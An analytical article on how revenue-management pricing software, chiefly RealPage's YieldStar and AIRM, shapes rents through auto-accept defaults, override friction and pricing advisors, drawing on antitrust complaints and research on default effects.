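# Auto-Accept Defaults and Override Friction in Pricing Software

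## How a software recommendation becomes a price

Landlords, hotels and shops use revenue-management software to forecast demand and to recommend or set prices. Often the software only recommends a price, and a person working for the seller accepts or rejects it. That person can reject the recommendation by keeping the old price or by entering a different one. People in the trade call entering a different price an override.

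Formally, a person sets the price. How much that person actually decides depends on how the vendor designed the approval step, and these designs vary widely.

### One apartment, one day

The most detailed public description of how pricing software turns data into rents comes from a lawsuit. In the amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice and ten states accused RealPage, a Texas software company, and several large landlords of sharing confidential data and aligning rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing and later settled with the Department, so no trial has tested these allegations. The description below follows the Department's account of how the company's two main products worked at the time, with dollar figures invented for illustration.

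Apartment 4C, for example, is a one-bedroom. The software recommends a single price for its floor plan, meaning the group of similar apartments in the same building. Yesterday that price was $1,800.

Overnight, the software takes in leases, renewals and applications from the building and its competitors. The antitrust case was about this use of competitors' records. The software forecasts how many apartments will be empty and how many applications will arrive, then checks whether leasing is keeping pace with the forecast. If it isn't, the software recommends a price change. It can also recommend one when rents move at comparable buildings, even if 4C's building is leasing as predicted. To size the change, it estimates a demand curve, which shows how many leases the floor plan would gain or lose at each possible price. Suppose it recommends $1,836, an increase of 2 percent.

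In the morning the property manager opens the approval screen. She can accept the recommended $1,836, keep the current $1,800 or type in another price. Suppose she accepts the recommendation.

The software next turns the floor-plan price into a grid of prices for each apartment, with one price for every combination of start date and lease length. It adjusts for the apartment's amenities, how long it has been vacant, and how many other leases will expire around the same time. Suppose that for 4C, a good view adds $25, six weeks of vacancy subtract $15, and a glut of leases ending next year adds $20 to the twelve-month term. The renter then sees a price of $1,866 for that term.

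The renter never sees the number the manager approved, because the software adjusts the rent for each apartment after the approval. The Department of Justice concluded that, because of these later adjustments, even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still charge rents shaped by competitors' data.

### What a designer can vary

Four design choices determine what the manager has to do each morning. The first is the default, which is what the software does if she changes nothing. In some designs, the old price stands until she approves a new one. In others, called auto-accept, recommendations within chosen limits take effect without individual approval. A highlighted "accept" button is weaker than a default in this sense, because the button does nothing if the manager is out sick, while auto-accept keeps changing rents.

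Override friction is the extra time, explanation or scrutiny that rejecting a recommended price requires compared with accepting it. One click may accept thirty prices while each rejection needs its own form, an asymmetry the Department alleges in RealPage's case. A rejection may also bring follow-up if someone reads it, phones about it or tells the manager's boss.

The last choice is what to display. A screen can show yesterday's rent, the range of nearby rents, the reasons for the recommendation, or only the recommended price. The first number shown may pull the manager's estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

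### Why people stay with defaults

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default saves the effort of finding and judging an alternative, and perhaps filling in a form. People may also read the default as advice from whoever designed the choice, which helps explain why defaults have less effect when people distrust the designer. Finally, the default can become the reference point against which people judge the alternatives, and they give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

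All three plausibly apply to a recommended rent. The manager can accept it quickly. Her employer pays for the software's forecasts, which implies that it endorses the recommendation. And once she sees $1,836 on the screen, she may feel that entering $1,810 gives away $26, even though $1,810 is $10 more than yesterday's rent.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared a group that had to opt out of some outcome with a group that had to opt in. The two groups differed by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points.

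Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect and two went in the opposite direction. Sampling error explained almost none of the variation between results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design drew on each of the three explanations. Effects were larger in studies that drew more on endorsement or the reference point, but not in those that drew more on effort.

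That last result is only weak evidence against the view that friction matters because, as Jachimowicz and colleagues point out, the studies hardly varied how hard it was to leave the default. Governments have varied it. Chile once let people decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, then began to require a notarized statement. The pooled studies include few changes like this, so we cannot use them to determine how a four-minute form affects a property manager.

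They also compare opting out with opting in, whereas approving each price by hand is closer to a required choice. In an organ-donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82 percent of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, and 42 percent did when not donating was the default. When people had to choose, 79 percent agreed, almost the same as under the donation default. A seller who switches from manual approval to auto-accept therefore should not expect a 27-point jump based on the average.

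### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are a kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how options are presented without forbidding any or changing the incentives much. Journals tend to publish studies of nudges that worked, and researchers disagree about how much this inflates the reported effects. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 nudge effects and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for selective publication and got 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, they got 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided.

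Other critics exempt defaults from their criticism. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but still named defaults as an exception. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial run by two American government nudge units, published or not. The average nudge in their sample moved behavior by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. They left default changes out of the comparison, noting that these tend to have larger effects. Both papers cite the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for treating defaults differently, so together they offer only one body of evidence for the exception.

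Jachimowicz and colleagues ran a standard check for missing studies, which suggested that the missing ones had larger effects and that including them would raise the average effect of defaults to 0.80. They advise caution because a companion test is unreliable when results vary this much. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) suggest in *Meaningless Means #1* that large effects might be missing because everyone already knows that defaults work, so few researchers bother to run another study. They also object to averaging at all, because interventions as different as a bigger plate of pasta and a bedtime text message have no common effect to estimate.

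Researchers still disagree about the average effect of nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. Under the same models, effects in the expected direction still average between 0.26 and 0.44. This is a weaker defense of nudging than it seems, because the positive half of any distribution has a positive average, but it does show that a mean near zero can hide nudges that work. A larger synthesis by Hu and colleagues, summarized in the 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, combined fourteen meta-analyses. Its average of 0.27 fell to roughly zero after a correction for small studies, though this correction can overshoot. Structure nudges had the highest uncorrected estimate, 0.40, but it was not reliably higher than the rest.

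Defaults probably affect choices, sometimes a great deal, but the 27-point figure should not be used as a forecast for pricing software. Time pressure may better predict where defaults matter. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, the advantage of a default grew when people had little time to decide and became trivial or disappeared when they had longer. A manager who has to decide on thirty prices before the leasing office opens is closer to the hurried condition.

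### What a rejection costs

A simple model shows how friction could work even on someone who is immune to every psychological effect above. The manager rejects a recommendation only if

g > c + p·k

Here g is what the manager expects to gain by rejecting a recommendation, c is the time a rejection takes, p is the chance that someone challenges it, and k is what she would lose if challenged. Everything except p can be measured in minutes of her time. The gain g includes only what she herself receives. Correcting a $20 error in a monthly rent is worth far more to the landlord than four minutes of the manager's time, but the manager does not receive the $20.

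The numbers here are illustrative. The manager has thirty recommendations and doubts six of them. Accepting all thirty takes one click, while each rejection takes four minutes, so rejecting all six would take 24. The six corrections are worth 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 40 minutes of her time. If each rejection also has a one-in-five chance (p) of leading to a 30-minute argument (k), the expected extra time, p·k, is six minutes. A correction must then be worth more than ten minutes, rather than four, to justify a rejection.

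| Cost of a rejection | Doubts she acts on | Expected time spent | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | None | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 4 minutes | Those worth 5, 8, 12 and 40 | 16 minutes | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| 4 minutes plus the risk of a challenge | Those worth 12 and 40 | 20 minutes | 28 of 30 (93%) |

Small disagreements are the first to disappear from the log. Her opinion of the thirty prices is the same in every row, yet the acceptance rate climbs from 80 to 93 percent, and someone reading only the log would mistake the increase for greater agreement. Small disagreements can also add up. If each new recommendation starts from the price she last accepted, and on ten successive mornings she accepts one she thinks is 1 percent too high, the rent ends up more than 10 percent above where she would have set it.

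Friction can also stop her from reading the recommendations at all. Suppose reading all thirty carefully takes her thirty minutes. If rejecting took no time, the doubts she found would be worth 70 minutes, more than the reading takes. If each rejection takes ten minutes on average, only two doubts are worth raising, and their net value is 32 minutes, barely more than the reading takes. If the chance of a challenge rises to one in three, the average rises to fourteen minutes. Only the largest doubt is then worth raising, and its net value is 26 minutes, less than the reading takes. So she clicks "accept all" without reading, and the 40-minute mistake goes through.

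Real managers do not calculate this sum, and the dread of a call from a supervisor is hard to measure in minutes. Still, the p·k term has support in formal theory. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person who combines private information with a yes-or-no recommendation and may face a penalty for deviating from it, such as an audit or a backlash. Such a person follows the recommendation more often than the information justifies. One result is that, under certain regularity conditions, the system should issue a recommendation less often when the penalty for deviating from it increases. A vendor that adds friction without changing how often it issues the recommendation ignores this result.

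### When friction helps

Some rejections of a recommended rent should be overruled. A manager may cut the rent because a quiet week has made her nervous, or hold it because the increase feels rude. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage told clients that a rejection should rest on something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction or renovation work in the building, and one client valued the review process because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. The Department cites both as evidence of pressure to comply, but they are also sensible reasons to review rejections. A manager who has to write down a reason may notice that she doesn't have one, and a good reason gives the vendor information missing from its data.

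Friction filters rejections by how much the manager cares, regardless of whether she is right. Suppose the two smallest of the six doubts were moods, while the doubts worth 5 and 8 minutes came from scaffolding about to go up outside the windows. A four-minute form would stop the rejections based on mood but not those based on the scaffolding. Adding the risk of a challenge would stop those too. A manager who is wrong but very sure of herself would reject the recommendation in either case.

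Adding friction only to rejections does nothing to prevent careless acceptance. If the worry is that managers act without thinking, the software should also make them pause before they approve thirty rents with one click.

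## RealPage's approval screen and auto-accept setting

According to the Department of Justice, RealPage's software made price recommendations slower to reject than to accept. Property managers could accept all of a building's recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and write a reason for each. The complaint quotes RealPage's training material, internal guidance and remarks from clients, though no court has tested the Department's account.

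The account covers two programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). The Department counted about 3 million apartments in properties that used one or the other. RealPage put the programs' share at less than 7 percent of rental units across American metropolitan areas in May 2023. That figure comes from RealPage's reply to its critics, which Gardner & Gardner, a firm representing the company in Oregon, sent to state legislators.

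RealPage sold a third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which gave the landlord less to approve. LRO sent its rents straight to the landlord's property-management system, where they appeared as the quoted rent, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025) against RealPage and six landlords. If a landlord temporarily set LRO's base rent below a composite of competitors' prices, the program undid the override at its next weekly calculation.

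### The morning review

RealPage asked managers to finish reviewing the day's recommendations by 9:30 each morning. For both new leases and renewals, the manager of apartment 4C can accept the recommended $1,836, keep yesterday's $1,800 or override. She can accept the recommendations for several or all floor plans at once, but the screen has no bulk option for rejecting them.

She can also open a chart that shows, for each floor plan, the lowest and highest rents at comparable buildings, after some smoothing, and where her own floor plan falls between them. The software never recommended a rent below the bottom of this range, though it could recommend one above the top. A revenue director at Greystar, the largest landlord in the country, told colleagues that competitors' data were "like the boundaries of the street you are driving on." The manager can check the recommendation against the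 chart, but the check is limited because RealPage drew the range from competitors' leases, which also fed the recommendation. Misleading lease records would distort both.

RealPage's screen counted keeping yesterday's rent as a rejection, so a manager had to explain why she had not changed the price. Most software lets users leave a number alone without extra work or an explanation. A manager who prefers to leave things as they are would normally keep the $1,800, but RealPage's rule made that the slower option. The Department does not describe what happened to the rent when a manager failed to finish by 9:30, so the default for manual approval is unclear from its account.

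### Which reasons counted

RealPage required every rejection to include "specific business commentary" about something the model could not take into account. The commentary also had to show a "strong sound business minded approach." Preferring a different price was not an acceptable reason.

This standard suits a manager who knows about the scaffolding outside the window, but works badly for one who thinks the software is misusing information it already has. Suppose twelve people toured the one-bedrooms last week and none applied. YieldStar and AIRM collected visit and application counts, so the manager cannot claim that the model lacked them. She objects that the model calculated the wrong price from them, and a rule about missing information does not cover that objection.

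The Department describes a real dispute of this kind. In 2023 a landlord told RealPage that AIRM was recommending rent increases at a property with too many vacancies, while comparable buildings were cutting rents. A senior RealPage executive answered that the model estimated little difference in demand between the current and recommended prices, and would recommend the highest price that did not affect demand. The executive may have been right, but the landlord's complaint concerned vacancies and competitors' rents, both of which the model already used.

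The form's wording also presented the software's rent as the price and the landlord's as a recommendation. According to the Maryland Attorney General, a landlord who wanted a different rent could "propose an override" and had to enter the rent that the landlord was "recommending."

Each rejection went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee, who could take a disagreement to the manager's supervisor. One client complained that the design was meant to persuade users to accept the recommendations and made it hard to do anything else.

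Other states have filed similar complaints, but not all of them add new evidence. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* describes the same screen in nearly the same words and cites the federal case in a footnote as the source of its quotations from RealPage.

### How auto-accept worked

With auto-accept on, a recommended change took effect without anyone approving it if its size was within both a daily and a weekly limit. The default limits were 3 percent daily and 8 percent weekly.

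A change larger than the limit still needed a decision, unless the client had switched on partial auto-accept, in which case the software moved the price as far as the limit allowed. In the Department's example, a recommended increase of 5 percent with a daily limit of 4 percent raises the rent by 4 percent, even though the manager has not accepted the recommendation.

For 4C's floor plan, a recommended increase of 5 percent would take the rent from $1,800 to $1,890. If the weekly limit leaves enough room, the settings give these results:

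| Auto-accept setting | Rent if nobody acts on the recommendation |
|---|---|
| On, 3% daily limit | $1,800 |
| On, 3% daily limit, partial auto-accept | $1,854 |
| On, 4% daily limit, partial auto-accept | $1,872 |
| On, 5% daily limit | $1,890 |
| On, 0% daily limit | $1,800 |

Small rent increases can add up without needing approval under the default limits. Two increases of 3 percent on successive days bring the rent to about $1,910, which is within the weekly limit, but a third would exceed it. The monthly rent can rise by up to $144 in a week without approval, which adds $1,728 over a twelve-month lease for a renter who signs at the end of that week.

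The client could change the weekly limit and the daily limit, which was 3 percent by default, or switch auto-accept off. Some landlords ran it only on certain days of the week. The closer the daily limit was to the largest change the software would recommend, the less it restricted automatic acceptance. AIRM sometimes capped recommended increases at 5 percent. When it did, a client with a 5 percent daily limit had approved every increase in advance, up to the weekly limit.

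The Department gives the default limits for auto-accept but doesn't say whether the feature was on by default. Under internal guidance for setting up a new property, staff were to make sure that auto-accept was "confirmed as 'on' with parameters in place." That could mean that the feature was already on, or that someone at RealPage was supposed to turn it on. Either way, it would have been on for a client who never opened the settings page. Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims* reported that RealPage agreed in the settlement to remove automatic acceptance unless the customer has set the limits manually.

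### Persuading clients to widen the limits

RealPage treated the default limits as a starting point. Training material for AIRM described a plan to introduce auto-accept, build trust, and eventually have clients who would "let auto accept run with very wide parameters." The same passage explained that this meant accepting all recommendations. When a client resisted wider limits, RealPage trained its advisors to hold an "accountability conversation" or go over short-term and long-term goals again.

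When clients did not want auto-accept at all, advisors learned to suggest switching it on with limits of 0 percent. At that setting, auto-accept never changes a price, and the client must still approve every change. The Department says this makes the next conversation easier, because the advisor only has to persuade the client to raise a number that is already on the settings page. RealPage also encouraged advisors to ask whether a client who was not ready for auto-accept was ready for revenue management.

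Widening limits gradually can be a sensible way to introduce automation. A landlord might allow changes of 1 percent for three months, compare the results with those from manual approval, and then decide whether to allow 2 percent. At the 0 percent setting, the software changes nothing by itself, so the client learns nothing about how well it would do. In the guidance the Department quotes, the end point was also fixed before any results came in. The Department quotes no advice from RealPage about when a client who disliked the results of wider limits should narrow them again.

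In his allegations against RealPage, the Maryland Attorney General quotes a company presentation on auto-accept: "Not an ask of the client. This is a command to the client." Taken literally, this conflicts with the federal account, in which clients could disable the feature and advisors had a fallback for those who refused. The presentation is better evidence of how hard RealPage wanted its staff to push auto-accept than of whether clients had to use it.

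### Greystar tells Willow Bridge its settings

The number of properties that used auto-accept is unknown. The Department alleges that "a significant number of landlords" handed over their pricing through auto-accept or other settings, but it gives no count. RealPage's reply to its critics gives acceptance figures but none for auto-accept. A count of properties with the feature switched on would be hard to interpret, since it would include those with 0 percent limits. A useful figure would be the share of price changes that took effect without a person's approval.

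Some landlords knew about each other's settings. In January 2018 the director of revenue management at Willow Bridge, a large property company, asked her counterpart at Greystar, which competed with Willow Bridge for renters, how it used auto-accept in YieldStar. Greystar's director sent back the company's standard settings, including the daily and weekly limits and the days of the week on which the feature ran. She later testified that she shared the information because the other woman was a "colleague."

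These settings stay useful to a competitor for longer than a list of today's rents, which is out of date by tomorrow. A competitor that knows them can work out how fast Greystar's rents can move before anyone at Greystar has to approve the change, and on which days. If it also uses YieldStar, it has a fair idea of how the recommendations behave. With both pieces of information, it might worry less about a sudden price cut or feel safer letting its own software run.

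The Department does not allege that Willow Bridge changed its settings after reading the reply, so the effect of this exchange on rents is unknown. In a similar exchange in September 2020, Greystar's director told Camden, another competitor, about Greystar's practices on accepting YieldStar's rates, its renewal increases, and its plans for the next quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that Greystar has since agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action over its use of RealPage and $7 million to settle a suit by nine states.

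### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan was within 1 percent of it. By that measure, landlords nationally accepted an average of 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, according to the Department. In its reply, as sent by Gardner & Gardner, RealPage similarly put overall acceptance below 50 percent, and between just over 40 and just under 55 percent in the twenty largest metropolitan areas from January 2020 to June 2023. The rate varied widely, even among properties run by a single client. RealPage acknowledged that it had advised clients to accept 80 to 90 percent of recommendations.

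Landlords' final prices differed from the recommended price by more than 1 percent at least half the time, even though they could accept recommendations in bulk and had to write an explanation for an advisor when they rejected one. The acceptance rate might have been lower without this friction, but nobody has published figures from a comparable group of landlords who could reject with one click, so the size of any effect is unknown.

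The figures also imply that auto-accept put the full recommended price into effect at most about half the time, because RealPage's test counts a recommendation as accepted when the software applies it in full and nobody changes the price afterwards. Partial auto-accept could account for some of the other cases, since it can leave a rent more than 1 percent short of the recommendation.

The Department argues that the 1 percent test understates the software's influence. Nearly 60 percent of final prices were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. A RealPage employee also thought that the gap between the recommended and final prices was a better measure of adoption than a count of acceptances. The gap does carry more information, but the wider bands take in a great deal. For 4C's floor plan, with yesterday's rent at $1,800 and a recommendation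 of $1,836, they work out as follows:

| Distance from recommendation | Share of final prices nationally | Range for 4C's floor plan | A decision inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% | $1,818 to $1,854 | Overriding with $1,820 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,791 to $1,881 | Keeping yesterday's $1,800 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,745 to $1,927 | Cutting the rent to $1,750 |

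A manager who refuses the recommended $50 increase and leaves the rent alone is within 2.5 percent of the recommendation. One who cuts the rent by $50 instead is still within 5 percent. If most recommended changes are small, a landlord could ignore the software for days and stay within the widest band, at least until the recommended price drifted further away. The Department does not provide the number needed to judge the 85 percent figure, which is how often yesterday's rent was already within 5 percent of the new recommendation.

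Even the 1 percent test misclassifies some decisions. If the software recommends $1,810 and the manager writes a reason for keeping $1,800, RealPage counts her rejection as an acceptance, because the two prices differ by about half a percent.

These figures can't show whether a manager was influenced by the recommendation or agreed with it independently. A manager who accepts $1,836 might have chosen that price anyway. Another manager may reject $1,836 and enter $1,815, but would have chosen $1,785 without seeing the recommendation. In that case the software raised the rent by $30, even though the log records a rejection. Telling these cases apart would require a record of the price each manager had in mind before opening the screen, or a trial that hid the recommendation from randomly selected managers.

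The Maryland Attorney General gives a very different account, in which overrides were "exceedingly rare" and RealPage rejected landlords' reasons except in extenuating circumstances such as a natural disaster. But national acceptance of RealPage's recommendations averaged less than 50 percent, which could not have happened if RealPage had enforced so strict a rule. Part of Maryland's evidence is a former employee's recollection that one landlord, Equity Residential, complied fully on new leases. Acceptance rates varied widely, so that may be true of Equity.

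The disagreement may also come from two different measures. Besides acceptance, RealPage's programs tracked "lease compliance," which appears to compare the rent on a signed lease with the rent the software had generated for that apartment. AIRM displayed compliance as a percentage, with 100 percent meaning no variances, and YieldStar's reports showed noncompliant rents as losses in parentheses. If a manager overrides a recommended $1,836 with $1,780, the software builds its grid of apartment rents from $1,780, and a leasing agent who quotes from that grid could score 100 percent on compliance. A landlord could therefore have near-perfect lease compliance and a low acceptance rate.

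The accounting format itself creates pressure against discounting. A discount that filled an empty apartment a month early may have made the landlord money, but it looks like a loss in a report that prints the difference in parentheses.

### RealPage's reply, and whether recommendations went down

RealPage (2024) said in a public statement that customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and that nobody punishes them for declining. RealPage also points out that a leasing office can still offer a discount or a free month after accepting a recommendation. The Department alleges that RealPage advised customers to eliminate such concessions.

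The low acceptance rate supports RealPage's narrow point that landlords could reject prices and often did. It does not refute the complaint about the screen, because a manager can be completely free to reject a price and still have to spend ten minutes defending the decision.

RealPage's other main reply is that the software recommended decreases as well as increases. The company said it would "routinely recommend price reductions" when apartments were not leasing fast enough, often before an owner would have thought of cutting the rent. RealPage did not say how many recommendations went each way. If decreases were common, auto-accept would have passed many of them on to renters without anyone having to approve them, and the managers most likely to resist the software might be those who wanted to keep rents from falling.

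The Department accepts that the software sometimes recommended decreases, but alleges that its rules, including one called the governor, held them back. Suppose 4C's floor plan has recently averaged $1,800. If the model calculates that $1,836 is today's best price and will bring in more revenue than yesterday, it recommends $1,836. If it calculates that $1,764 is best but that revenue will be lower than yesterday, the governor recommends the recent average of $1,800 instead. The daily and weekly limits apply to the size of a change, so they don't correct this bias against decreases. A landlord on auto-accept would get the increase but not the decrease, and the screen would show no change on the day the decrease was withheld.

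Rejections did not always favor renters either. At a meeting of YieldStar clients in May 2021, a RealPage employee said that acceptance had grown by 11 percent in six months. Rents were recovering from the pandemic, and managers may have found the recommended increases easier to accept. One client at the meeting was still rejecting recommendations at about a third of the client's communities, explaining that the model had been too slow to respond there and that they were charging more than it recommended.

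## RealPage's pricing advisors and the vendor's interest in acceptance

RealPage's pricing advisors reviewed rejections and also went over each day's prices with the landlord's staff. According to the Department of Justice, most landlords had an assigned advisor, who approved the prices that both sides agreed on.

### A disputed price, hour by hour

Suppose the software recommends raising the rent for 4C's floor plan from $1,800 to $1,836, but the manager wants to cut it to $1,775 because two of the apartments have been empty for a month. She enters $1,775 and her reason before 9:30, and both go to the advisor. If he agrees, he accepts her price within the hour. If he doesn't, he takes the dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who typically supervises her.

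A RealPage manager told clients in a training session that the advisor would "stop the process and reach out to our partners," meaning the property manager's supervisors. The Department doesn't say which rent applied during that discussion. If it was the previous day's rent, a renter who signed then would have paid that amount, without the proposed increase or cut.

The Department's account is clearest that disagreements over direction, such as this one, went to the manager's superior. If she had wanted a smaller increase, escalation would have depended on whether the advisor accepted her reason. She therefore has a motive to hide that she wants a cut. In the earlier illustration, a rejection took her ten minutes on average. If asking for a cut makes the 30-minute argument certain, a rejection takes 34 minutes, and only the largest of her six doubts justifies that much time. She could instead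 enter $1,805, which is still an increase, as the software recommended, and might spare her the argument. The log would then show an override, but not that she wanted to lower the rent.

As written, the rule also applied to a manager who wanted to raise a rent that the software recommended lowering. The Department doesn't say how often managers in disputes wanted a higher rent than the software recommended and how often they wanted a lower one.

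On an ordinary day, the last person to approve the price worked for RealPage, the company that sold the software. RealPage's 2026 job advert for a *Revenue Mgmt Advisor I* describes advisors reviewing recommendations "with or on the customers behalf." When advisors review them on the customer's behalf, perhaps nobody at the landlord looks at the price before it takes effect. Renters similarly alleged in their class action that RealPage's clients had to be willing to outsource their "daily pricing and ongoing revenue oversight," according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee.

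RealPage promises on its marketing page, *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations*, that "customers always have the final say." The escalation procedure fits that promise if the customer is the landlord, because the regional manager who settles the dispute works for the landlord. But the property manager, who knows about the two empty apartments, doesn't make the final decision.

### What clients agreed to

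Landlords who took the advisory service also agreed to change how they ran their leasing offices. The Department of Justice lists three terms: clients would quote prospective renters only rents from YieldStar or AIRM, change leasing agents' commissions to "motivate sales behavior that is consistent with the objectives of revenue growth," and use revenue growth instead of occupancy as the official measure of the software's performance.

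The Department doesn't describe the new commissions, and their effect on discounting depends on how they are structured. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 percent of the value of each lease she signs. A one-year lease at $1,800 a month earns her $108. If she cuts the monthly rent by $50 to persuade a hesitant renter, she loses $3 of commission, but if the renter leaves without signing, she loses all $108. A percentage commission therefore does little to discourage discounts. To discourage them, a landlord would have to withhold commission on leases signed below the software's price, or pay a bonus when the whole building reaches a revenue target.

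Whether a recommendation looks like a success can depend on whether it is judged by revenue or occupancy. A building with 100 apartments, 95 of them rented at $1,800, collects $171,000 a month. If the software raises the rent to $1,890 and three tenants leave, the building collects $173,880. Revenue rises 1.7 percent while occupancy falls three points. A manager who wanted to cut the rent and fill the building cannot win the argument, because her employer has already agreed to judge the result by revenue.

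Revenue is a sensible measure for an owner, since anyone can fill a building by charging too little. But judging the software by revenue also made it easier to defend one of its most disputed features, a "revenue protection" mode described in the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint. When the software predicted that demand was too weak to fill the target number of apartments, it lowered the target and looked for the price that earned the most from fewer leases. In June 2023 a landlord with many apartments to fill told RealPage that "something in your model is broken" because rents were not falling much. RealPage replied that the model still predicted more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher prices. The landlord had a strong complaint about occupancy, but the model was doing its job if the goal was revenue and its forecast was right.

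These terms may also explain the "accountability conversation" with clients who were reluctant to widen their auto-accept limits. The advisor called the client to account for holding back, although a vendor is normally accountable to its client for results. The Department doesn't report what advisors said, but an advisor could point out that the client had already accepted revenue growth as its goal and present tight limits as a failure to pursue it.

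### Training the client's own reviewers

Some landlords employed their own revenue managers, and rejections could go to them instead of to RealPage. RealPage first required them to pass a multi-day certification course. They observed pricing calls with property managers, led some themselves and took a written exam. Employees of different landlords sometimes took the course together.

Software companies often certify their customers' staff, and a revenue manager needs to understand the model to judge objections to it well. The Department sees the course as a way to get competing landlords to use the software alike. Certification meant that the landlord paid the reviewer instead of RealPage, which matters if the worry is that a vendor's employee will defend the vendor's product. It did less to change how the reviewer judged a property manager's reasons, because the reviewer had learned the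 job from RealPage.

RealPage's advisors often worked for more than one landlord in the same neighborhood. The Department found at least 683 zip codes, across 96 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, where one advisor was responsible for properties managed by different landlords. It alleges that RealPage took no steps to keep advisors from serving competing properties. An advisor with several buildings nearby may know the local market better than any one manager does, but if two competing managers want to cut their rents in the same week, the same advisor may be arguing against both. The zip code count doesn't measure how often this happened.

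### Why a vendor wants its prices accepted

One reason RealPage wants clients to accept its recommendations is that it sells the software on the promise of higher revenue. It advertises results "up to 7%" better than the market. In its case study *Moving From Manual Pricing to Refining Revenue*, an operator with 20 properties in the Southeast beat its market by 7 percent after replacing manual pricing. RealPage credits its software, data and advisory services together, so the case can't show how much the advisors contributed. The study also covers only one client, chosen by RealPage. Because "up to 7%" is a maximum, a gain of 1 percent would also fit the advertised claim.

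A client can't get such gains from recommendations it ignores. If following every recommendation would add 5 percent to revenue and each ignored one adds nothing, a client who follows 45 percent of them gains about 2.25 percent. A new employer in the neighborhood or a refurbished lobby could easily change revenue by that much, so the client may not be able to tell whether the software is worth its fee. That figure is right only if the rejected recommendations were as good as the accepted ones. If managers mostly reject the bad ones, the client keeps more of the gain, and pushing managers to accept more could reduce it.

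RealPage also markets its software as a time-saver, saying it cuts daily pricing reviews "from hours to minutes." A manager who spends the morning writing reasons for overrides and arguing with an advisor doesn't save that time, and the quickest way to save it is to accept the recommended prices.

RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) called it "common and expected" for a landlord to follow 80 to 95 percent of recommendations over time. That is about twice the national average acceptance rate by RealPage's own 1 percent test. The document may have used "follow" more loosely, to include prices that only came close to the recommendation. If it didn't, the average landlord was far below the normal range, and RealPage could blame almost any client's disappointing results on improper use of the product.

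Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed for renters the same month, alleges that RealPage told landlords they had to accept at least 80 percent of prices for the service to work best. It also cites a RealPage employee who said that landlords adopted 80 to 90 percent of prices without deviation. The later national figures contradict the employee's statement, at least for landlords as a whole, but not the allegation about what RealPage told its clients.

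In the same document, RealPage "strongly advises" customers that always agreeing with the model may be a sign of ineffective use. It lists factors the software may not account for, including roadworks, apartments that aren't ready and a new building across the street. This is the best evidence that RealPage did not want blind acceptance. But the document was public, and the goal in RealPage's internal training on auto-accept was for clients to accept every recommendation. The training is better evidence of what RealPage told its advisors.

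### What advisors were rewarded for

The 2026 advert says advisors review price recommendations "to ensure customer adoption and satisfaction," and RealPage's *Revenue Management Advisor II* gives senior advisors the same duty towards strategic customers. A job-board copy of another RealPage advert adds that advisors should communicate the value of revenue management to clients and look for chances to sell them more RealPage products. "Adoption" can mean accepting the software's prices or simply using the software. Either way, the advisor who judged a manager's objection to a price was also responsible for keeping the manager's employer happy with the product.

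The advisors' duties don't show that they earned more when clients accepted more prices. The Department of Justice describes their training and daily work without mentioning such a bonus. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from rewarding employees for getting clients to accept prices, but a ban in a settlement doesn't prove that the company had been doing so. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The renters' case also ended without a trial, in settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

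The claim that RealPage needed high acceptance to keep its customers is also an inference. A landlord that sees no gain from the software has less reason to renew, but it also needs an alternative. The Department reports that RealPage estimated its share of the market for commercial revenue-management software for apartments at 80 percent or more. A vendor with that large a share may keep some clients who are unsure that the product works.

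Rejections also make it harder to check the model. If the software recommends $1,836, the manager charges $1,800 and the apartment leases in four days, nobody learns whether it would have leased at $1,836. A vendor might therefore want more acceptance just to find out whether its recommendations are right. But if managers accepted every recommendation, it would be hard to separate the effect of price from the effect of demand. The software raises rents when it expects strong demand, so its records would show high rents alongside many applications. Managers who sometimes charge a different rent, and record why, can help separate the two effects. The best data would come from small random changes in price, which don't require managers to accept more recommendations.

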